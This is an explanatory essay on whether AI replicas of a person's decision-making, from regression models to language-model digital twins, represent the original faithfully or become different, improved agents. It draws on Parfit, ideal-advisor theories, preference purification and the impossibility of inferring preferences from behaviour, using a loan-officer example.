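# Is an AI Replica of a Person's Decision-Making a Faithful Self or a Different, Optimised Agent?

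## What a replica of someone's decisions is

A replica of a person's decisions is a system that takes a new case and returns the decision that a particular person, the original, would make. Its builders work from records the original has left behind, such as past judgments, interview transcripts, survey answers and ordinary messages. Calling the system a replica does not imply that it is conscious or that it is the person.

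Most current work calls such a replica a "digital twin". *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reserves that term for a model of one real individual, as distinct from the cruder persona bot, which is built from traits such as age, gender and political party and so represents a whole segment of people. Researchers can combine individual twins to model a segment, but they can't recover individuals from a model of a segment. Kinzinger and Hartmann concede that no set of inputs captures a person completely, so every twin is a "lossy representation". They want a twin realistic enough to be useful, including the person's gaps in knowledge and the predictable lapses from rationality that behavioural economists study.

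That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a replica does not tire towards the end of a shift or suffer from a bad night's sleep. Records seldom contain such things, so the replica can lack them even if its builders did not set out to remove them. One could argue that the replica then shows the person's judgment more clearly than the person does, or that it has become a different, though similar, decision-maker.

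### How builders make one

The oldest way to replicate someone's decisions is to fit a statistical model to their judgments, which needs no AI. In 1923 Henry Wallace proposed using such a model to study how expert corn judges think. He drew on work by Hughes, who had asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn and then fitted a model to a typical expert's ratings. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that the model closely matched the experts' ratings but had little relation to the eventual harvest. The model also showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

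Armstrong sets out how to build such a model today. The analyst lists the cues, meaning the pieces of information that the expert might use, and includes some that the expert may not know about: an interviewer can believe that she is judging job skills while a candidate's looks or accent sway her. The expert then judges a set of cases. Armstrong suggests at least 20 if the cases are invented and more than 100 if they are real, since in real files the cues tend to move together and their effects are hard to pull apart. An ordinary regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments:

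Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

Each X is a cue, each b is its weight, a is a constant, and Y′ is the expert's judgment. The model describes the expert rather than the world because it predicts that judgment, whereas a normal forecasting model would predict the real outcome.

Suppose a doctor judges two patients with identical cues differently, one on Monday and one on Thursday. The equation gives the same answer for both, so her inconsistency ends up in the residual, the part of her behaviour that the equation doesn't fit. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes attributes the method's success to the way the weights distil an underlying policy from variable behaviour. This doesn't require the doctor to compute weighted sums in her head. Dawes uses Hoffman's earlier term "paramorphic" for a model that simulates a judge's output but need not share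 the judge's mental process.

A newer method starts from a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a text plausibly. Before anyone adds information about the person, it is called the base model. The builder pastes the person's record into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), every prompt opens with the sentence "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human." The participant's profile follows, with an instruction to treat it as evidence about behaviour rather than as a script. These records can be long. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset of more than two thousand people who each answered 588 questions. The model receives 500 of each person's answers and has to predict the other 88. Kinzinger and Hartmann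 use a German household panel with over 900 answers per person from a single year, and the interview-based agents of 2024 used transcripts of two-hour conversations.

No record of a person is complete, however long it is, and the base model fills the gaps. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) uses a prompt stating that the model's identity is "defined ONLY by that text", meaning something the person wrote, but no instruction can make that true. If the text doesn't mention punctuality, the model still answers a question about it, using what it has learned about people in general. The same study also gives the model a questionnaire without any personal text. Any builder needs that comparison, because answers that stay the same when the person's text is removed were never specific to the person.

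Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself. *Prompting-in-a-Series* (2025) defines it as updating a pre-trained model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, with examples of the task. Adjusting all the weights takes a lot of computing power, so builders often train a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. What the replica picks up depends on the examples. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes a model that imitates how someone talks, fine-tuned on transcripts marked with the timing and rhythm of speech. Such a model won't necessarily decide as that person does. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) found that personalising the way twins talk did not make their rehearsal conversations more predictive. Twins with a personal adapter repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls, compared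 with 6% for the twin without one, so imitating a person's manner made the content of the conversations worse. This was only one design, and an adapter trained on decisions instead of talk might do better.

Fine-tuning on human decisions also often combines the decisions of many people. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a model trained on ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. Centaur models how people choose, and it becomes a replica of someone only if a builder adds a record of that person's decisions.

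Whole-brain emulation would involve scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate its neurons and their connections on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. The idea is useful mainly as a contrast with the other methods, which copy decisions without copying what produced them. An emulation would reproduce the decisions by copying their causes. Presumably it would also tire and worry as the original does, unless somebody edited it.

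### Fidelity, authority and identity

Someone who asks whether a replica is "really" the person it copies may be asking about fidelity, authority or identity. Fidelity is how closely the replica's decisions match the person's, measured by giving both the same new cases. Authority is whether the replica may make binding decisions on the person's behalf. Identity is whether the replica is the same person, continuing in another medium.

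Someone can predict another person's decisions with high fidelity without being that person or having the authority to decide for them. A woman who can predict everything her husband will order in a restaurant is still not her husband, and he may object if she orders for him. Conversely, a lawyer with a power of attorney can sign for a client whose tastes the lawyer barely knows.

Political theorists have long distinguished resemblance from authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book, in which descriptive representation is judged by how accurately the representative resembles the represented. Formalistic representation, in her terms, rests on authorisation and accountability. It has no standard of quality. One can ask only whether the representative holds the position legitimately and whether the represented can impose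 sanctions. So a vendor who shows that a replica agrees with a person in nine cases out of ten has not yet given her a reason to let it sign anything, though a poor match would be a good reason to refuse. Even a perfect match would not establish that the replica is the same person without a further argument about what makes a person the same person.

### A loan officer with three habits

Suppose a loan officer is harsher late in the day, when she is tired. After one of her borrowers defaults, she refuses more people for a while because she is shaken. She is lenient towards applicants who are rebuilding their finances after a bankruptcy, whatever the hour or her mood.

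A person's decision-making habits can be sorted into bias, noise and preference. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that bias is the average of error and noise is its variability. His co-author Olivier Sibony stressed to McKinsey Quarterly that noise is only unwanted variability, since some variability is harmless or even welcome. Much of the noise that troubles organisations is disagreement between colleagues. A replica of one person raises a narrower problem, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* lists as occasion noise. For example, the same radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. A preference is something a person wants or values, not an error. Anyone who calls a habit a bias has to name the standard it departs from.

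The officer's late-day harshness is noise, because the same file would get one answer at nine and another at five. (It also lowers her average approval rate, so part of it would strictly count as bias.) Cambridge Network's *Loan applications processed around midday more likely to be rejected* reports a similar pattern among credit officers at a real bank who handled struggling borrowers' requests for easier repayment terms. They granted more of these requests in the morning than around midday, and the researchers estimated that the bank would have collected about $500,000 more if its officers had made every decision early in the morning. The researchers attribute the pattern to fatigue, which the bank's records don't measure.

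Her reaction to a default is less clear. If the borrower's trouble has no bearing on the next applicant, the extra refusals are also noise, caused by fear. But if the borrower defaulted because a local factory is closing, a good officer should learn from it and be somewhat more cautious. An outsider could not tell from the refusals alone whether she was acting out of fear or had learned something.

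Her leniency toward applicants with a past bankruptcy is systematic, so it cannot be noise. It is a bias relative to the bank's goal of being repaid if these applicants repay less often than others whom she would refuse. She may, however, believe that people who have failed once should get a second start, and accept some losses for that reason. In that case it is a preference, and a replica that lacks it misrepresents her. One way to decide is to show her the repayment figures and ask whether, on reflection, she endorses the habit, which she may never have noticed.

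How much of a loan officer remains in her replica depends on which of her habits the builder removes. Without her late-day harshness, the replica treats every file as she treats files in the morning. She would probably accept this version as herself, since it does nothing she does not already do on a good day. Removing her reaction to defaults as well gives the replica a settled policy, but it may lose whatever she was learning from events. If her leniency is also removed, only some weights on income, debt and employment remain. If the bank then corrects those weights against its repayment data, they drift towards the bank's own scorecard, and a replica of a colleague would drift to the same place after the same corrections. A builder could also remove the leniency alone. That replica would still be short-tempered at five o'clock and jumpy after a default, but she would have better grounds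 for disowning it than for disowning one that lacked her moods and kept all her convictions, including the leniency.

The method often determines which habits are lost, without anyone choosing them. A regression on the contents of the files omits the fatigue and the fear, but keeps the leniency if bankruptcy is among the cues. If the analyst adds the time of day as a cue, the fatigue comes back. A language model with her interview in its prompt will probably reproduce her views on second chances, which she is glad to explain, but not a harshness she has never noticed. If bankruptcy did not come up in the interview, the replica will reflect the base model's tendencies towards bankrupts instead of hers.

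Consistency can also make a bad habit more harmful. In Armstrong's example, academic reviewers are biased against surprising findings, and a researcher with such a finding should hope they are inconsistent, because then they will sometimes accept one. Likewise, if the officer's leniency is a mistake, a replica will make it every time.

### Delegate and trustee

How closely a replica should match a person's decisions depends on its job. A delegate decides as the person would, while a trustee decides by its own view of what is good for the person.

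The classic source of the contrast is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of 3 November 1774. A colleague had told the voters that their instructions should bind their member of parliament. Burke disagreed, telling them that a representative owes his constituents his judgment as well as his industry, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He argued that government is a matter of reason, not will, and that binding instructions put the decision before the discussion, when those who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. A delegate replica has a similar weakness because its record always predates the case it is deciding.

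Burke's model of the trustee only partly fits a replica. Burke told Bristol that its member of Parliament should serve the general good of the nation and oppose the city's interest where the two conflicted. A replica acting as one person's trustee has only that person's good to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andrew Rehfeld's point that the old contrast between trustees and delegates combines whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment the representative uses, and how far the representative responds to sanctions. Pitkin wanted to keep both sides of the contrast, with the representative acting independently in the interest of the represented, but in such a way that they do not object to what is done in their name.

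Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, turned the two roles into instructions for language models. As a delegate, the model predicts how a voter with a given profile would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimates how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter, and the vote goes to the higher total. In the simpler of their two versions the total is

U = α · u(short term) + (1 − α) · u(long term)

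where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the near future counts. The voter's profile goes into both procedures. The estimates of what is good for the voter, though, come from the language model, so the trustee's "own view" is in practice the base model's. Fulay and colleagues also point out that researchers usually score such systems against the preferences people express, which amounts to testing them as delegates. A fidelity score suits a delegate. For a trustee a mismatch may be a failure or may be the very service that the person wanted, and the score cannot separate the two.

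Even a replica acting as the loan officer's delegate has an ambiguous job, because she decides differently at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon, and it has to follow one pattern or the other. If it follows her morning decisions, it still applies her own policy. A replica acting as her trustee could go further and overrule her leniency if it estimated that the losses would harm her career. If the bank tunes the replica to maximise repayment, without regard to what she would decide or what is good for her, it serves the bank and is neither her delegate nor her trustee.

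## Philosophical arguments about sameness, authority and improvement

The loan officer's replica is not the loan officer, whether it serves as her delegate or her trustee, and no advance in AI could make it her while she is alive. This follows from an argument about copies that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an imaginary machine for travelling to Mars.

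### Copies and survival

In Parfit's thought experiment, a machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys her body and sends the scan to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The woman who steps out on Mars seems to remember stepping in on Earth, and many people would say that she has travelled. Parfit then supposes that a newer scanner leaves the traveller's body intact. The woman on Earth and the woman on Mars now both claim to be the person who stepped into the scanner.

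The woman on Earth and the woman on Mars can't both be the traveller. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has only to itself, as opposed to the similarity between two things that are exactly alike. If both women were numerically identical to the traveller, they would be numerically identical to each other. But one may have a headache while the other has none, and nobody can both have and lack a headache at the same moment. So at least one of them is someone new. David Lewis tried to soften this conclusion by supposing that two people had shared the traveller's body before the scan, but even on his account there are two women afterwards.

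The same holds for the loan officer. Her replica may refuse a loan while she is asleep. The bank could also run forty copies of it at once, and they could not all be her, however well each one predicts her decisions.

If she has died and the bank keeps only one replica, it has no rival, and the question is whether enough of her has carried over. Parfit counts direct psychological connections, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. A belief or trait that persists also counts. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many of these connections as hold from one day to the next in almost every actual person's life. Overlapping chains of strong connectedness make up psychological continuity, and on the view Parfit develops, continuity without a rival is enough for identity.

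A replica built from a record of decisions falls far short of that. It may keep the officer's habits of judgment, which are connections of a kind, but it has almost none of her memories. The replica can repeat a story she told an interviewer about her first default, but so can the interviewer, who has no memory of the default itself. A two-hour interview or a few hundred survey answers hold a tiny part of what she remembers and intends on an ordinary day, so the replica lacks most of these connections even if, as Parfit was willing to accept, any cause can carry them and a transcript could do as well as a brain. Remembering also normally involves having an experience, and nobody has shown that a replica has any. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues allow for this in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* when they write that such systems can reproduce "aspects or signs"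 of a person's psychology.

Parfit concluded that identity matters less than people think. He argued that we have reason to care about the psychological relation instead, which comes in degrees. Someone might therefore be glad that her way of judging applicants will outlast her, as a teacher is glad when her pupils carry on her methods. But carrying on her methods doesn't make the pupils the same person as their teacher or give them authority to sign for her.

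Improving a replica does not affect whether it is the same person as the original. A woman who gives up smoking or starts to sleep well is still the same woman, so losing her fatigue would not by itself turn a replica into someone else. Because the replica was already distinct from her, any loss when a builder removes her habits is in how well it represents her.

### Permission to act

A replica, like the lawyer with a power of attorney, doesn't have to be the person it acts for. In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a test of when its use is acceptable, the "minimally viable permissibility principle", which Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* takes as a starting point. According to the principle, people may create and use a digital duplicate of a real person if five conditions hold:

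- The person has given informed consent to the creation of the duplicate and to its continuing use.
- The duplicate brings at least some minimal benefit, which others could recognise as one.
- Third parties know that they are dealing with a duplicate.
- Someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
- Nothing about the situation calls for the real person to be present.

Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible, not that it makes the duplicate a good idea. A duplicate that fails one condition may still be permissible for some other reason. One duplicate they think passes is DigiDan, a language model that Anna Strasser and her colleagues built to write like the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett agreed to it and to its proposed uses, although he also wanted the law to ban what he called "counterfeit people". If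 someone is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evenings and sends a duplicate, this fails the condition about presence, because the spouse wants that person's attention and not merely a conversation.

For the loan officer, most depends on consent. Danaher and Nyholm say she must know who is copying her and why, be able to try the replica before anyone else uses it, and be free to withdraw at any time. They also require fresh consent whenever the replica's form or use changes. Her agreement to a replica that decides as she does would therefore not cover a version without her leniency. The bank would have to tell her what it had removed and ask again.

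The principle has no threshold for accuracy. Danaher and Nyholm list better decisions among the possible benefits, giving the example of a doctor at the end of a long shift who could use a more rational duplicate of himself, and they list poor representation among the harms. One replica can bring both. A corrected version of the officer might save the bank money but give everyone a false idea of how she treats people who have been bankrupt. Danaher and Nyholm also consider the objection that an employer would rather build a new system for the task than copy a worker along with her flaws. They answer that some workers are worth copying. That is true of a celebrated professor but less convincing for a loan officer, and each correction gives the bank less reason to put her name on the replica.

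Danaher and Nyholm expect the condition about harm to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. A replica may still be running somewhere after the person withdraws her consent. A commentary in Tech Policy Press therefore argues that ethical conditions are not enough and proposes enforceable legal rights as well.

### What a better-informed self would want

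A builder who removes the officer's tiredness and mistakes from her replica may claim that it decides as she would at her best. Philosophers have debated a similar claim since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, usually as a theory of what is good for a person.

The simplest theory of a person's good is that whatever she wants is good for her. It fails when a man wants to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. The obvious repair is to ask what he would want if he knew all the facts. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of this repair to two intuitions, that a person's good must have something to do with what moves her and that full information would improve her motives. But a fully informed self has different needs. In an example from a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, but her fully informed self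 would have no wish to do so because it already knows them.

Philosophers therefore turned the informed self into an adviser. Peter Railton, quoted in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), holds that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith gave a similar account of what a person has reason to do. In one of his examples, a man has just lost a game of squash so badly that he wants to hit his opponent. A calm, fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the angry man walks over, he will probably throw a punch, so the calm version would advise him to leave.

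An argument for the improved replica could go like this:

1. What is good for a person is what her fully informed and rational self would want her to want.
2. A replica without her fatigue, fear and bias is close to that self.
3. So where she and the replica disagree, the replica's decision is better for her.

Such a replica is probably not close to that self. Railton's adviser knows everything relevant, including what each option would be like to live through, whereas a replica that never tires can still be ignorant. Another difference is that the adviser in Smith's squash example doesn't tell the player to do what the adviser would do. A tireless replica might clear eighty files a day, while a good adviser would tell the officer to leave the borderline files until the morning. Railton's account also concerns the officer's own good, but her decisions are about other people's loans. Smith's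 version fits those decisions better because it covers reasons for action in general.

Smith, however, expects fully rational people to converge on what they would want done in the same circumstances. If he is right, his version has the awkward consequence that perfected replicas of two loan officers would give the same advice, and a bank would gain nothing by copying either. Tubert defends the adviser model in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* but disagrees with Smith's use of it. She argues that the adviser's recommendations still depend so much on the actual person's psychology that they can only yield reasons connected to that person's own motives. If so, even a heavily corrected replica would have something personal to preserve.

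Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" theories, argued that the adviser's wishes do not settle what is good for a person, because a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and the adviser may care about other things. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, describes a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. If the woman has none, she may not care that the adviser wants her to be gentler, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the chocolate pie that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want. Rosati's adviser therefore has more feeling than the person, which complicates the assumption that an ideal self is unemotional.

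Rosati also doubted that the idea of an ideal adviser is coherent. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop, and appreciating each life from the inside takes a particular kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reached a similar conclusion and called the approach "unworkable". He imagined an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Those memories might be nothing like the lives as she lived them, and the process might drive her mad. An adviser used to knowing so much might even decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

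Another of Sobel's objections applies directly to replicas. A person's outlook changes, so her ideal adviser at thirty may disagree with her ideal adviser at fifty-five. Somebody has to choose between them or combine them. A builder makes that choice, knowingly or not, when she decides which years of the officer's record to use. crazy88 and a co-author suggest a parliament of simulated selves from different times that vote and trade with one another. This answers the objection only if there is a good reason for choosing which selves to include.

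Most of the replies to Rosati and Sobel lower the standard the adviser has to meet. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument on LessWrong, collects several of them. Stephen Campbell thinks that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it without living it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts personal ideals among the adviser's motives, in answer to Rosati's complaint that the adviser ignores what kind of person someone would like to be. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments threaten only accounts that demand full information. Rosati herself accepts asking what someone would care about in "ordinary optimal conditions", meaning free of emotional distress and aware of the information available.

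An officer who has slept well is in ordinary optimal conditions, so if a replica lacks only her fatigue, she does not have to accept anything alien to her. The objection becomes stronger as the builder adds knowledge and capacities that she has never had.

David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should idealise desires at all. *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. Checking the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct those desires first. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealising against this challenge, although he had attacked full-information theories fifteen years earlier. He argues that a desire deserves authority when it responds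 to what the option is really like. Similarly, people who test ice cream cleanse their palates between flavours so that they taste only the ice cream, and they can do this without any view about which flavour is best.

Sobel's answer allows builders to remove whatever keeps the officer from seeing an application as it is, including her fatigue and some of her fear. They may remove her leniency only if it rests on a false belief about how often former bankrupts repay.

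Shemmer points out that Railton's adviser has to adjust her own wishes to suit the person she advises, and that Railton gives no standard for doing so. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for the person, and the theory was supposed to explain what that is. Shemmer proposes instead that the advice must be something the person could in principle reasonably accept, at least through someone she has reason to trust. A replica's decision to overrule the officer would then have to be justified to her, and saying that she would want it if she were wiser would not justify it.

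Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for the goals of a very powerful AI, coherent extrapolated volition, applies the same idea to humanity. The AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", where their wishes agree. In a comment on the post by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky separates predicting a person from working out what that person wants. An accurate model of the man with the glass predicts that he will drink the bleach. To help him, the AI has to replace his beliefs in the model with true ones and run it again. Yudkowsky warns that getting coherent values out of a messy model of a human is harder than this suggests, and choices don't reveal preferences without assumptions about how people err.

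### Endorsement and feeling

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt offered a way to tell which of a person's desires are her own. He described an addict who craves a drug but also wants to be free of the craving. When this man takes the drug, Frankfurt argued, a force other than his own will moves him. Another addict is happy with his craving and would renew it if it faded, so it belongs to him. The two men differ in their second-order desires, meaning their desires about which desires should move them.

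A replica that predicts the unwilling addict's choices perfectly will buy the drug every time, even though that is what he least wants anyone to do in his name. The officer's late-day harshness is a milder case of the same conflict. If she wishes she did not treat people worse at five o'clock, a replica without the harshness leaves out nothing she regards as hers.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, and asked why they should have any special authority. Frankfurt later replied that a person can be satisfied with a desire, in the sense that she has no interest in changing it, and then needs no further endorsement. But people can also be satisfied in this sense when they are tired. The officer may approve of her severity at five o'clock, seeing it as vigilance, and be ashamed of it at nine the next morning. Her endorsement varies with her condition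 just as her decisions do, so a builder who relies on it should ask her more than once.

Frankfurt's test gives no result for the officer's leniency until she notices it. Buss adds, in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, that someone who adopts an ideal endorses a way of being and assumes that it really is good. So if the officer learned that most of her second starts end in deeper debt, her own ideal would give her a reason to change. She still has to do the endorsing herself. A builder can easily make a replica that approves of its own decisions, but that approval is no evidence about her.

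Samuel Scheffler has argued that feelings are part of valuing itself, whereas Frankfurt's test may suggest that they are simply things for a person to accept or reject. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes believing it is worthwhile, being prone to certain emotions about it, regarding those emotions as appropriate, and treating it as a source of reasons. We would doubt that someone valued a friendship if she felt nothing when it ended.

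If Scheffler is right and replicas feel nothing, then the officer's replica doesn't value second chances, even if it grants exactly the loans she would grant. A delegate may not need to value them, since the applicant gets the loan either way. The absence of feeling matters more when something new happens. Suppose the bank starts selling bad debts to an aggressive collector. The officer's sympathy might make her uneasy about lending to people she would previously have approved. The replica may go on approving them, because it has a record of her approvals but not the sympathy behind them.

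Emotions also differ in what they are about, so a builder can't treat them all as the same kind of distortion. The officer's sympathy is about the applicant, but her tiredness isn't, and her fear after a default is about the earlier borrower, though it carries over to the next one. Since Scheffler's account of valuing includes the sense that an emotion is appropriate, the officer could disown the carried-over fear and keep the sympathy without giving up anything she values.

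### The rational agent inside

Economists met the same problem in measuring how well off people are. They traditionally judged this by whether people get what they prefer, and assumed that preferences don't shift with the setting. Experiments undermined that assumption. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers picked a snack for delivery a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same.

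Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The builder of an improved replica proposes to do almost the same thing.

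One version of the method already resembles such a replica. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has the patient's answers to a survey about risky health outcomes. The answers contradict one another. The doctor first fits a model with room for two known distortions, the misweighting of probabilities and the extra weight that people give to losses. For a gamble with a probability p of outcome x and otherwise no change, a simple form of such a model is

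V = w(p) · λ · u(x)

where u is how much the patient cares about the outcome, w turns the stated probability into the weight that the patient gives it, and λ is greater than 1 for losses and equal to 1 for gains. The doctor then sets w(p) = p and λ = 1 and chooses with the corrected model. The patient's u survives and the distortions go. It is an elegant method, but it assumes that dreading a loss is always an error. A pianist who dreads losing the use of a hand may simply know what she cares about.

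Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on a picture of a person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but fatigue, inattention and temptation in the shell prevent it from acting on them. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent. Rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, and there is no reason to expect that removing the errors will uncover a complete set of preferences.

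They make the point with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings and unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what cake does to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it, but he may still find that neither option is better, all things considered. If he then takes whichever is at the front because he feels like it, he has made no error of reasoning. His choice depends on the position of the cake just as Joe's does, and there was no hidden preference to recover.

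The loan officer may be in Joe's position with a borderline file, which she approves in the morning and refuses in the afternoon. Tiredness is a better reason to discount a decision than the position of a cake, but the morning decision isn't necessarily her real one. It also depends on her mood, and she may have no settled view about how much risk a second start is worth. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when a household pays more than it needs to for identical electricity. Repayment data could reveal mistakes of that kind in her predictions, but it can't establish how much weight she gives to mercy.

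A more cautious form of purification handles this better. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices people made while their attention or judgment was impaired, and ranking two options only where the remaining choices agree. Their method would drop the officer's late-afternoon refusals and leave some files undecided, so a replica built this way would sometimes have to hand a file back to her.

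Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. Hausman questioned the claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that there is little evidence for them, and he distinguished his view from the behavioural economists'. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, conceded that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can hold a person's preferences to a standard of coherence without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside her.

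This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. It leaves open which of several coherent sets of preferences is hers, as a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais illustrates. Most people would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. If u measures how much someone values a prize and u(0) = 0, the first preference means that

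u(500,000) > 0.10 · u(2,500,000) + 0.89 · u(500,000)

and subtracting 0.89 · u(500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 · u(500,000) > 0.10 · u(2,500,000)

which is the reverse of the second preference. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found the theory, gave the inconsistent answers himself when he first met the problem. He redescribed the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, thought again, and changed his second answer. He could have restored consistency equally well by changing the first, and an analyst who had only his original two answers could not have known which one he would give up.

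## How a better decision could be defined and measured

Anyone who wants to show that a replica decides better than the original is in the position of the analyst who had only Savage's two answers. To call a decision better, one must first separate what the person wants from the ways she goes wrong, and a record of her decisions doesn't come with that separation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching her for longer would not supply it either. (This is Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and not the Armstrong who wrote about judgmental bootstrapping.)

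### Several explanations of one record

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two mathematical objects. The first is a reward function, R, which scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1 and so represents what she wants. The second is a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a rule for what she does in each situation. Her skill, her biases and her lapses all belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

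p(R) = π

where π is the policy she actually follows. They assume that the observer already knows π completely. Such an observer can predict everything she will do and has nothing more to learn from watching her.

Suppose the loan officer approves a borderline file at nine in the morning and refuses the same file at five, and she never faces any other situation. At least four explanations would fit her two decisions.

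| Explanation | What she wants | How she turns it into decisions | What a replica with her wants and no errors would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | To approve at both hours | Succeeds at nine, does the reverse at five | Approve at both |
| Cheerful | To refuse at both hours | Does the reverse at nine, succeeds at five | Refuse at both |
| Flawless | To approve at nine and refuse at five | Always succeeds | Approve at nine, refuse at five |
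| Perverse | To refuse at nine and approve at five | Always does the reverse | Refuse at nine, approve at five |

With two situations and two possible decisions in each, there are only four policies, and the last column contains all of them. All four are therefore consistent with the instruction to do what she wants without her errors, until somebody specifies which of her decisions are errors.

The general proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces her policy, π. Together they explain her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour is compatible with every reward function, including one that rewards bankrupting the bank.

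Nobody would believe that, and the usual remedy for a surplus of explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this remedy fails. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function is a short step that yields her policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
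2. The flawless explanation is an equally short step away from the policy. It gives one point for whatever she does and none for anything else, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The perverse one is nearly as short.
3. A believable explanation needs far more detail, because it has to specify how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

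A preference for simplicity therefore favours explanations that nobody accepts. It also can't choose between the tired officer and the cheerful one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and the reversed explanation costs only two minus signs. The cheerful officer in the table is exactly the tired officer with both signs reversed. So simplicity gives a builder no reason to prefer a replica that approves all her borderline files to one that refuses them all.

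The results about simplicity hold for programming languages in which the steps above are short to write. The claim that believable explanations are complex is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence of how much people's judgments of rationality vary. Even if the conjecture were wrong and human error had a short theory, the reversed explanation would remain, because it is as short as the explanation it reverses.

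Still, people do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. Most readers of the table will have picked the tired officer at once, because they know how a long day affects people and regard that effect as interference. This is sensible, but the builder has to defend it as an assumption, because nothing in the officer's decisions supports it over the alternative.

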